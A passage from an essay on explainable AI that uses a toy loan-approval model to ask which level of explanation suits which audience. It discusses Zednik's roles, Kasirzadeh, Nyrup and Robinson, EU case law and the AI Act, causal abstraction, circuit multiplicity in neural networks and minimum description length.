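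One reply is that truth and causation determine which explanations are candidates, and the listener's needs only select among them. Harding and colleagues already count a "because" statement as true only if it names an actual cause, so their account would only need to add a requirement that the speaker choose a true statement. Halpern and Pearl describe a similar requirement for their own definition and say that adding it would not significantly change their discussion. The applicant who can't pay off debt would be no worse off, because "you would have got the loan with an income in band 3" is true and about as short as the false rule.

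The reply also helps with a worry that Räz raises. If the person asking for an explanation can freely decide whether an answer is adequate, explanation becomes trivial and might depend on their mood. Räz calls this radical context dependence and rejects it. If someone asks which small changes to their application would reverse the decision, an adequate answer has to match the model's actual boundary between approval and refusal, whatever the person would like to hear.

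But a strict requirement of truth would exclude many useful simplifications. "The model approves everyone whose income is at least as high as their debt" is false, because of the one exception. Räz thinks that explanations have to be both factual and understandable, and that these demands conflict. A simplified explanation can mislead a layperson who doesn't know how it differs from the full one, but a list of all the differences can overwhelm them. Räz suggests that an expert could guide each person through the differences that matter for their goals, although this would be expensive. The loan model is simple enough that the bank could just mention the one exception, for people in the top band for both income and debt.

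Flattery is a different problem from falsehood. Harding and colleagues make the reward depend on what the listener does and on the actual situation, so an explanation gets no credit for making the listener feel good. They mention that the cost of a message could include politeness, which would make the listener's feelings count. They also assume that the speaker is perfectly cooperative, which a bank may not be. A bank could mention a true cause that discourages an applicant from making a justified complaint. Requiring the explanation to be true wouldn't prevent this, but the explanation would still score badly if it left the applicant worse off.

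Flattery is harder to keep out when researchers measure how good explanations are. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, points out that people trust and understand models better when the models match their expectations. An explanation may therefore score well in a user study because it agrees with a user's mistaken expectations. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some faithfulness to suit the user. Even simplifying an explanation makes it persuasive in this sense.

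Herman's first proposal is to do the two jobs separately. Researchers would produce the most faithful explanation they can, then adapt it to the user. For example, they might fit a decision tree with 40 levels of questions and then cut it to 10. They can check the first step without asking users, and see how much faithfulness the second step loses.

The second proposal is to include the user's expectations openly in the score that an explanation has to minimise. It adds the term *C* × Σ(what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)², where *C* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the user trusts their own judgment. Suppose an applicant believes that the bank approves everyone in income band 3 and above. If a rule's score is its number of errors about the loan model plus *C* times its number of disagreements with the applicant, the applicant's own rule scores 5 and the fully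 accurate rule scores 5*C*. The accurate rule has the lower score whenever *C* is below 1, but if *C* is close to 1, even a small bonus for brevity would give the applicant's mistaken rule the lower score. Herman's first proposal seems safer, because researchers have a record of the faithful explanation before anyone adapts it.

### Variables that are new to the listener

Harding and colleagues assume that the listener already knows about every variable in the explanation. Bob doesn't know whether Alice went to a salon, but he knows that salons exist and can cause tans. They acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce variables the listener didn't know about, and that their model can't yet handle this. They suggest that a later version could represent the listener's knowledge as a hierarchy.

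This is a serious gap for explaining AI systems. An applicant may never have thought to compare income bands with debt bands, and a feature inside a neural network may be new to everyone. The account also gives no general method for choosing variables. In the pigeon example, somebody had already decided to distinguish scarlet, crimson and blue. Theories in which people choose variables that compress their experience might help fill this gap.

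Adding variables to a model also makes it easy to produce unhelpful explanations. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that sometimes has no picture for unknown reasons, even though the picture tube works. Under their definition, the missing picture may have no explanation. But if someone adds a variable for the unknown fault, that variable can explain it. They compare this to doctors naming a cluster of symptoms and then using the name as an explanation. A viewer who learns only the name of the fault still doesn't know how to get the picture back.

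## Fifth view: a role or a question fixes the level

To apply the fourth view, a bank would have to find out what each refused applicant already knows and plans to do. It can't do that for thousands of people, and developers usually design explanations before anyone has applied. On the fifth view, the level depends either on the recipient's role or on the question they ask, and a bank can often predict both without knowing the individual.

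People usually ask the questions typical of their role, but an applicant who suspects discrimination may ask an auditor's question. This applicant should get the usual explanation for applicants if the role fixes the level, but the one for auditors if the question does.

### Marr's levels

The best-known version of this view uses David Marr's three stages of analysis, which he called levels. Each has its own questions:

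- **Computational:** what does the system do, and why is that appropriate in its environment?
- **Algorithmic:** how does it do it, step by step?
- **Implementational:** where in the hardware do the steps take place?

One of Marr's examples is a supermarket cash register. It adds up prices, which is appropriate because addition matches how shops charge for several items. It might add digits from right to left and carry, using either metal wheels or electronic circuits.

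Zednik applies these questions to AI systems. For the loan model, the table of 16 verdicts answers the what-question. The how-question is about the software's steps, such as comparing income with debt and then looking for the special case. The where-question is about which machine runs the software.

Zednik's why-question is less obvious, because answering it means looking at the world outside the model. The loan model would be tracking a real pattern if people with high debts for their income often failed to repay. Zednik contrasts this with a probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs. It sorted them correctly only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Someone who knew only what the network did with those photographs would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

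### Matching questions to roles

Zednik takes his list of roles from Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, who distinguish people by what they do with a machine-learning system. He then gives each role its typical question:

| Role | In a bank | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data | What? |
| Executor | Back-office employee who makes the decision | Why? |
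| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why? |
| Data-subject | Past applicant whose data trained the model | Why? |
| Examiner | Regulator or auditor | Why? |
| Creator | Developer or hardware engineer | How? Where? |

The argument for matching explanations to roles is that people need to know different things to do their jobs. A teller has to know to enter a date of birth as year, month and day. A back-office employee has to know that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A developer who wants to change the model's behaviour might need to know that it has learned a category roughly like "foolhardy" and puts people who once fell for a Ponzi scheme in it. Zednik considers all these explanations equally legitimate, so none of them is the real explanation that the others simplify.

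Zednik builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defines a system as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person doesn't know everything relevant about it. Zednik replaces the person with a role. This lets a bank use the scheme in advance, but nothing in Humphreys's definition supports the change.

The roles also match the questions somewhat loosely. Zednik first says that examiners ask why, but in his conclusion he groups them with developers as people who ask how. He also notes that applicants may ask a where-question, because the country where their data is stored determines which privacy laws apply. If an examiner can reasonably ask either why or how, knowing that someone is an examiner isn't enough to choose the explanation. This favours the version of the view on which the question fixes the level.

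### How much a question settles

Asking how the model works can settle the choice between the two error-free loan rules, because only one matches the software's steps. But if someone asks what the model does, both rules and the full table are correct answers.

The four questions also don't determine how much detail to give. For example, Zednik describes heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an input that contributed most to the output, as particularly fine-grained answers to what-questions. Other answers to what-questions must then be coarser, so knowing the type of question isn't enough to settle the level of detail. A bank that knows which question it is answering still has to decide whether to mention the exception in the loan rule.

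A defender could reply that the questions should be more specific, like the contrastive questions that van Fraassen discusses. Suppose the applicant with income 2 and debt 3 asks which changes to either their income or their debt would have got them the loan. The answer is an income in band 3 or above, or a debt in band 2 or below, and there isn't much left to decide about the level of explanation. But the more specific the questions become, the harder it is to predict them from a person's role. A bank can be fairly sure that applicants will ask why it refused them, but not which alternatives they have in mind.

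### Which questions an applicant may ask

Zednik assigns why-questions to applicants, but not how-questions. One of his reasons is that personal data belong to the applicant, whereas the structures and processes that handle the data belong to the company. This is a claim about rights rather than about what applicants need to know, so someone could reject it without disputing any fact about applicants or models.

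Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects more generally that people's needs for knowledge are not enough to match explanations to audiences, because social and ethical values matter too. Her example is Nora, a competent candidate whose job application fails because of an algorithm's recommendation. Most XAI methods would show Nora which of her features counted against her. Kasirzadeh adds explanations that cite the designers' choices about which features represent a candidate, which data trained the algorithm, and which mathematical methods and goals it uses. Each choice partly explains Nora's rejection, because a different one could have changed the result. Similarly, an applicant whose income is just below the edge of a band might have got the loan if the bank had drawn the line slightly lower. None of the four descriptions of the loan model covers this, since they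 all treat the bands as given.

Kasirzadeh also thinks the six roles leave out people who assess AI systems from outside, such as ethicists, policymakers and social scientists. Adding roles would easily fix this, but the objection about values is harder to answer, because someone has to decide whether Nora is entitled to ask about the designers' choices or only about her own features.

One of Kasirzadeh's examples is less convincing. Suppose the algorithm recommended rejecting Nora because she is a woman. Kasirzadeh says that citing her gender isn't a good explanation, even if it is true and Nora understands it, because gender should not have been a factor. But values can determine which questions deserve an answer without determining which answers are correct. Her gender seems to be a good explanation of a bad decision, and it's what Nora would most need to know if she wanted to sue.

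Kasirzadeh also does not want every kind of explanation in every case. She thinks an algorithm that sorts pictures of dogs by breed for entertainment needs much less explaining than one that affects people's lives. So the right explanation may also depend on what is at stake, which is separate from the person's role and the wording of their question.

### Two purposes for one doctor

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, replace the role with an audience and a purpose. They say that a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information that lets it draw the inferences the purpose requires. Whoever is discussing the system sets the purpose, regardless of what the audience wants. For example, when Mo's fridge breaks and he says his friend Jill understands it, he is right if Jill can repair it, even if she has no interest in doing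 so. A hospital could therefore decide what its doctors should be able to do with a model and choose explanations accordingly, without asking each doctor what they want.

Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within 12 months. It is a linear function of nine inputs, taken from brain scans and a few clinical details, and it was right about 88% of patients in a separate set of data. Its developers described it as having good interpretability. Nyrup and Robinson consider three purposes:

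- **Research.** Neuroscientists need to compare the model with earlier findings. This is fairly easy, because the model is simple and its inputs correspond to things neuroscientists already study, so the model is highly explainable for this purpose.
- **Deployment.** Physicians may have to decide whether to use the model at a hospital with different kinds of patients. They need to know why its correlations hold, but activity in one of the brain networks it uses can change with depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty, among other things. Nobody knows whether such differences would spoil the predictions.
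- **Clinical reasoning.** Physicians may have to combine a prediction with other evidence, such as a blood test. If the brain activity that the model measures also produces the substance in the blood, the test adds less than it seems to. Physicians need to know whether the two are connected.

The same physician could be involved in both the deployment decision and the clinical reasoning, and would need different information for each. So a person's role doesn't seem specific enough to determine which explanation they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) also proposes a more detailed way to describe the people who need explanations and what they need.

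However, this example is weaker evidence about the level of explanation. The model is already simple enough to write on one line, and no finer or coarser description of it would help the physician, because the missing knowledge is about brains.

Nyrup and Robinson also describe a case that better supports choosing one level for a whole group. When a hospital introduced a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. They didn't want it to explain what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. All the clinicians had the same options, so it made sense to leave out the cause for all of them.

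Nyrup and Robinson don't offer a way to choose the purpose. They accept that if the only purpose were to help a patient's relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, astrology could provide a good explanation for relatives who believed in it. They would object that doctors should have other purposes, such as telling the truth. This seems right, but the explanation then depends on a prior ethical decision, much as Kasirzadeh says.

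### One record with several answers

If people in one role can have several questions, it may be a mistake to give each role its own explanation. *Explanation for Whom?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, begins with a developer and a regulator who disagree about whether a chart of which features mattered explains anything. It proposes a single record of each decision, with a separate, labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions and any differences between the answers left visible.

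For the applicant with income 2 and debt 3, part of such a record might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would have got this applicant the loan? | Income band 3 or above, or debt band 2 or below |
| Which general rule covers this refusal? | The model refuses everyone whose income band is below their debt band |
| Does the model refuse anyone else? | Yes, people in band 4 for both income and debt |

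The bank can write this without knowing who will read it. An applicant who has an auditor's question can read the auditor's answer, which makes it harder for the bank to give applicants and auditors conflicting accounts. But someone still has to decide which questions are legitimate and how detailed each answer should be. They now choose a level for each question instead of for each role.

### A supervisor's four levels

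Financial supervisors have to make such choices for people they will never meet. In a 2020 discussion paper on the governance of AI in finance, the French supervisor ACPR proposed four levels of explanation. Applied to the loan model, they might look like this:

| Level | What the explanation should provide | For the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the algorithm is for, and how its outputs vary with its inputs | It uses income and debt bands to approve or refuse loans |
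| Justification | Why it produced a result | The applicant's debt band was higher than their income band |
| Approximation | Roughly how it works | The income-and-debt rule without its exception |
| Replication | Proof that it works correctly | A detailed check of the code, the data and all 16 verdicts |

The ACPR made the level of explanation depend on who will receive it and how serious the risk is. One model can therefore need several levels, with a short justification for customers and something close to replication for an auditor. The same auditor might examine a model for large mortgages more deeply than one that picks advertisements, because the risk is greater.

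This is a sensible way to decide how much effort to spend on explanations. But the four levels address different questions, so they don't show that two audiences need different answers to the same question. Each level also allows several explanations. For example, "roughly how it works" would permit the income-and-debt rule and arguably the much cruder rule about income band 3.

### A refused phone contract

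The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is about what a company must tell someone affected by an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, but the company refused, citing trade secrets.

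An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law because it had told CK little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough, so she went to court again. There was also evidence that the information the company had given her was wrong, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

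The second court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it produced with the same method over a year. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

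The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company also couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

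The Court based this on what the information is for. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, and they can't do so effectively unless they understand the reasons. The Court didn't ask whether CK was good at mathematics, and the same standard would apply to an accountant, so in this respect the ruling fits the fifth view well.

The ruling fits Zednik's matching of questions to roles less well. He thought that the GDPR might entitle applicants to know which factors counted, but not how the system calculated the outcome. The Court's "procedure and principles" seem to cover at least part of that calculation. Applicants' need for knowledge didn't change in 2025, so this again suggests that the questions belonging to a role depend partly on people's rights.

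The ruling also gives another audience more detail. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the protected information to a court or the supervisory authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This matters in a case like CK's because a short explanation, though easier to understand than a formula, may be harder to check.

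### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act also separates two audiences. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it properly, and must supply clear instructions. The AI Act's *Article 86* gives people affected by a deployer's decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions in which a human takes part, according to agentliability-eu's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*.

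An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amended AI Act's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and its list of exceptions doesn't include Article 86. The right to an explanation therefore already formally applies, 16 months before providers of credit-scoring systems have to give banks the information they may need to provide explanations. It is unclear how much practical effect the right has until then, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed.

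Each article specifies an audience and roughly what that audience should be able to do or learn. It leaves the rest, including the level of explanation in the sense of particular variables or an amount of detail, to providers, deployers and eventually courts.

### A default for the class or the right level for each member

These institutions set a standard for a whole class without showing, or needing to show, that one level is right for every member. The Court of Justice reasoned from the wording, context and purpose of the GDPR, not from studies of what people understand. Its standard is also a minimum, because it said only that the "mere communication" of a formula isn't enough. A company can still send the formula as well to a statistician who wants it.

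The loan model shows how a default explanation can go wrong. Suppose the bank tells every refused applicant, "We approve people whose income band is at least as high as their debt band," and leaves out the exception to this rule. Applicants would reasonably conclude that they could qualify by either raising their income or cutting their debt until the two bands match.

| Refused applicants | Number of types | Is the letter right? |
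|---|---|---|
| Debt band 2 or 3 | 3 | Yes, both routes work |
| Debt band 4, income band 1, 2 or 3 | 3 | Only about cutting debt, because raising income to band 4 leads to another refusal |
| Debt band 4, income band 4 | 1 | No, it implies that the bank should have approved them |

The rule is wrong about only one of the 16 types of applicant, but the letter misleads four of the seven types who would receive it. Adding the exception would fix this, but it would also add a sentence that most people in debt bands 2 and 3 don't need. The bank could instead write two letters and choose between them by debt band, without asking applicants anything, because their debts are in their applications. Some of the apparent variation between people is therefore variation between cases, which the fifth view can handle with narrower classes.

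Narrower classes don't help with the two applicants from the fourth view, who both have income 2 and debt 3 but different plans. Only the one who wants to borrow more needs to know about the exception, and the bank can't tell from the application which one that is. The sepsis clinicians were easier to serve as a group because they would give the same treatment whatever the cause, while refused applicants can do many different things next. The bank could mention the exception to everyone, which is easy when there is only one, but a real credit model may have hundreds. It could also send the short letter and let people ask for more. The GDPR gives people the right to have a human intervene in many fully automated decisions, so an applicant with unusual plans might at least have someone to ask.

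## Does a general space of descriptions single out a level?

Each of the five views starts with a few candidate explanations and a reason to prefer one of them. Some researchers start instead with a space of descriptions, meaning all the descriptions of a system that a formal framework allows, from finest to coarsest. If one description in such a space were clearly the best, we could choose it without knowing who was asking. The loan model is small enough to test by counting whether there is such a description.

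### Counting the descriptions of the loan model

To describe the model more coarsely, someone can sort the 16 types of applicant into groups and ignore the differences within each group. There are 10,480,142,147 ways to do this, from one group of 16 to 16 groups of one. Most of them put some approved and refused types in the same group, which loses information about the model's decisions. Grouping the 9 approved types and the 7 refused types separately avoids this. There are 21,147 ways to group the 9 approved types and 877 ways to group the 7 refused types, so 21,147 × 877 = 18,545,919 groupings keep the two apart.

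All 18,545,919 descriptions are faithful to the model's output, because every group has a single verdict. Both error-free loan rules are among them. The rule with one exception groups together the six refused types whose income is below their debt, and puts the type with income 4 and debt 4 in a separate group. The rule that screens out debt band 4 divides the refused types into a group of four and a group of three.

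There is only one coarsest faithful grouping, with all the approved types in one group and all the refused types in the other, and it only repeats the output. An applicant would learn only that the model refused them because they belong to a type it refuses. "Debt is higher than capped income" picks out the same seven refused types and is more informative, but only because of how it describes them. The finest grouping is the full table of verdicts.

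Many of these groupings differ only in how they treat approved types, which may not matter to someone the model has refused. For the applicant with income 2 and debt 3, it's enough to choose one group that contains their type and no approved types. Each of the other six refused types can be in or out, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible groups. Here are six of them:

| Group | Number of types |
|---|---|
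| Income 2 and debt 3 | 1 |
| Income 2, and debt 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Income 1 or 2, and debt 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Income below debt | 6 |
| Every refused type | 7 |
| Income 2 and debt 3, or income 4 and debt 4 | 2 |

Hardly anyone would choose the last group, but nothing in the count rules it out.

### Why similarity doesn't settle it

The last group seems odd because its two types have little in common. Perhaps a good description groups similar types together, but in 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that this requires some properties to count for more than others. People call his result the "ugly duckling theorem", after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that if all properties count equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

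The proof for the loan model counts predicates, which are yes-or-no properties of the types. Two predicates count as the same if they are true of exactly the same types, so each predicate amounts to a list of the types that have it. Each of the 16 types is either on the list or not, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 predicates. Two types share a predicate when both are on its list. Each of the other 14 types can be on or off that list, so any two types share 2¹⁴ = 16,384 predicates, whichever two one picks. The applicant with income 2 and debt 3 therefore has exactly as much in common with someone who has income 4 and debt 1 as with someone who has income 2 and debt 4.

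Similarity therefore requires weighting the predicates first, and the result depends on the weights. Suppose only the eight income and debt bands count. The applicant, with income 2 and debt 3, then shares one predicate with the approved type that has income 3 and debt 3, and none with the refused type that has income 1 and debt 4. If "income below debt" also counts, with twice the weight of a band, the refused type becomes more similar, by 2 to 1.

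The theorem doesn't require the weights to come from the explainee. They could come from what applicants can change, or from the bank's software, if we count only the properties it computes. Using the software would make the weights independent of the audience. It would also require a way to tell which properties a system computes, which is harder for a neural network than for a few lines of code.

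### Causal abstraction

The main formal tool for this is causal abstraction. Researchers treat the network as a detailed causal model and the proposed explanation as a simpler one, and they choose a mapping that translates the states of one into the states of the other. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if interventions on the two agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition like this:

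τ(Run(L with change *i*)) = Run(H with change ω(*i*))

L is the detailed model, here the network, and H is the simpler one. τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions in the same direction. Intervening on L, running it and translating the resulting state must give the same state as translating the intervention first and running H with it.

In practice, researchers often copy a value from one run into another. Suppose part of the loan software seems to record whether income is below debt. An engineer can run the software on an approved applicant with income 4 and debt 1, but replace that part's value with the one from the run for income 2 and debt 3. If the part does what it seems to do, the software will now refuse the applicant. The rule with the exception predicts this. The other error-free rule begins by checking whether debt is in band 4, so it fails the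 test if no step in the software makes that check. Causal abstraction can therefore separate the two rules, while counting cannot.

A general space of descriptions doesn't single out a level, though. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) proves that every abstraction of the standard kind can be built with three operations: leaving out variables, merging variables and merging values. The definition doesn't specify when to stop. One example in the 2025 paper is a 13-variable network that checks whether two inputs match, whether two others match, and whether those two results agree. One abstraction of it is a seven-variable circuit made up of four inputs, the two comparisons and the output. Leaving out the comparisons reduces this to five variables, and then merging the inputs reduces it to two, an input and an output. This last step is always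 available. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* notes that a two-variable model can represent any input-output behaviour, and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) confirms that such a model is an abstraction of the network. For the loan model, the two-variable model would be the table of 16 verdicts.

Two different descriptions of a circuit can also be equally fine-grained. Suppose a circuit computes whether its first two inputs match and, separately, computes the final answer in one step. Those two values together determine whether the other two inputs match, so someone can redescribe the circuit as one that makes both comparisons and then combines them. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this a translation. It loses no information. Which description seems natural depends on which interventions one treats as basic, so the variables problem arises here too.

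### Mappings that fit almost anything

Philosophers of mind had a similar problem decades ago. Some proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states, and critics replied that this was far too easy to satisfy. Requiring the system and the computation to agree under interventions is much stricter, but still not strict enough if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

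Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are, and the order of the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers. Every layer must also keep all the information about the input and have, for each possible output, a state that leads to it. Roughly, the match is perfect because the mapping itself can recover the input from a layer's state, work out what the algorithm would do and pick a state that makes the network do the same.

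Their experiments suggest that this also matters in practice. They measured how often a network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction. On a task like the one with two comparisons, simple linear mappings fitted the expected algorithm much less well in a small network's third layer. Flexible mappings fitted it almost perfectly in every layer and reached over 80% even on networks with random weights.

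They also used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete stories such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. The algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks the right one. Flexible mappings matched this algorithm with 100% accuracy to untrained models of every size, which couldn't do the task at all.

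No kind of mapping got much above 50% for one comparison-task algorithm, which starts by copying the first input. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible mappings were too limited to find it. More importantly, the name-order mapping did badly when they tested it on names that weren't in its training data. That is a good reason to reject it, whoever wants the explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which mappings to allow. But somebody still has to decide which new cases a mapping should handle.

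The usual solution is to allow only linear mappings, because many researchers believe that networks store information linearly. In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on whether this is enough. They trained mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations to make the gender of a sentence's subject control the number of the verb, so that "man" would go with "is" and "woman" with "are". English has no such rule, and a model that has learned English shouldn't have one either, but the interventions worked. One direction in the model's activations separated men from women, another controlled the verb, and the mapping had connected them.

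A more worrying case involved a plausible explanation, as researchers had suggested that language models add two-digit numbers the way people do, carrying a one when the last digits add up to more than nine. Sutter and colleagues found a "carry" variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that passed the test. A successful intervention on it changes the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they removed the part of the activations that the mapping used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This suggests that the model didn't rely on the variable, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Sutter and colleagues conclude that passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

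### Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

Even without exotic mappings, several explanations of the same network can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for incompatible explanations. Such explanations have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places.

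One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, which means that it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched it in two ways:

- **Location first.** They looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right outputs by themselves, and then tried to interpret the neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.
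- **Algorithm first.** They started with two candidate algorithms and used interventions to look for each in the network. They found both, with 159 perfect mappings between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the location-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, a search of just the last few layers found 3,209 valid circuits.

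Preferring simpler explanations didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question whether it should, since it seems strange to dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node. They add that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the network. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of explanation depend on what people want to do.

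These rivals are mostly alternatives at one level, so they count against a single right explanation more directly than against a single right level. Many of them may also pick out the same mechanism in different ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in five language models. The models had to continue a sequence by copying what had followed the same tokens earlier, and only the tokens' frequency varied. The 75 circuits had different connections for common and rare tokens, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency generally helped with other frequencies too. In every model except the smallest, a core that most frequencies shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

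Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit can look up to 85 percentage points more accurate when tested at a coarser level. The coarser test, which is the common one, keeps every outgoing connection from the chosen components, while the finer test keeps only the chosen connections. So a researcher may have to choose a level before testing whether an explanation is faithful.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a less reassuring result from a single small language model, GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of analysis settings, all from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed procedure then turned each circuit into the kind of statement that the EU AI Act might require, for two audiences at three levels of detail:

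| Audience | Detail | Different statements | Pairs of settings that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Coarse | 2 | 39.5% |
| Affected person | Medium | 4 | 66.0% |
| Affected person | Fine | 8 | 67.4% |
| Overseer | Coarse | 3 | 57.3% |
| Overseer | Medium | 9 | 73.2% |
| Overseer | Fine | 12 | 76.8% |

Analysts disagree less over coarser statements, but largely because there are fewer possible statements, so agreement is a poor guide to the right level. With two possible statements, no more than about half of all pairs can disagree, so a disagreement rate of 39.5% is almost four-fifths of the maximum. For the finest overseer statements, the rate is 76.8%, a little over four-fifths of a maximum of about 92%.

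At the medium level of detail for overseers, the most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones. Mahale also found almost no correlation between what different circuits did, so they don't seem to be one mechanism described in different ways. These results come from one model and one task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident, so the problem may be worse for some inputs than for others.

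### Diagrams that have to agree with behaviour

Causal abstraction needs a candidate explanation to test. Gauderis and colleagues instead start from the network, rewrite it as simpler parts and then explain those parts. They draw the network as a string diagram, where boxes are processes and wires carry data between them. Boxes can be connected end to end, with one feeding the next, or placed side by side to run in parallel. The diagram shows only how the parts are connected. A separate assignment gives each box a function, such as multiplication by a table of learned weights.

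There are then two ways to explain a box. One mapping, I_S, goes directly from the box and its place in the diagram to a description in human terms. Another, I_C, describes the function by how it behaves. The two must agree:

I_S(*f*) = I_C(*f*)

Mathematicians say the two routes commute. Suppose an engineer labels a box in the loan software "checks for fraud", but the box compares income with debt. Anyone who watched what the box did with its inputs would describe it differently, so the label fails the condition.

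This excludes invented labels but allows trivial ones. Gauderis and colleagues point out that one could describe any part as "a mathematical function", which is valid but useless. Their framework requires explanations to be compositional, meaning that one can work out what the whole does from the parts and how they fit together. They say this requirement defines the valid explanations but "does not distinguish the good from the bad", so they add two criteria for ranking them. The description of each part must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, within a margin of error the user sets. Among the explanations that meet this standard, the shortest is best.

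### Minimum description length

The preference for short explanations comes from a principle in statistics called minimum description length. The best model of some data is the one that minimises

L(model) + L(data given the model),

where L is a length in bits. The second term is the cost of correcting whatever the model gets wrong. For the loan example, the data are the 16 verdicts and the "model" is a rule that describes them. Naming one of the 16 types takes 4 bits, since 2⁴ = 16, so a simple way of writing corrections would have these costs:

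| Rule | Errors | Bits of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 7 | 28 |
| Approves income band 3 and above | 5 | 20 |
| Approves when income band is at least debt band | 1 | 4 |
| The same rule, with its exception | 0 | 0 |

The rule with the exception needs no corrections, but it is about 4 bits longer than the rule without it, because it has to specify the same type. The totals are therefore about equal. Minimum description length gives no reason to count the exception as part of the explanation rather than as a correction to it, but a bank has to decide between the two when it writes to an applicant.

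Gauderis and colleagues avoid this tie by treating accuracy as a limit. Researchers know everything about a network's behaviour, so they can fix how much error to allow and then find the shortest description within that limit. The description keeps the exception if the user allows no errors, and drops it if the user allows errors on one type in 16. The framework works with either limit, so the user chooses between the two descriptions.

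### A cost from the model and a cost from the person

It is hard to measure the length of an explanation in human terms directly. Gauderis and colleagues use the sum of two costs instead:

- **Representation cost**, L_rep, is the number of bits it takes to describe the diagram and the function in each box. They consider this objective.
- **Interpretation cost**, L_int, is the number of bits it takes to connect those functions to human concepts. They consider this subjective, because it depends on how far the functions are from the interpreter's own way of thinking.

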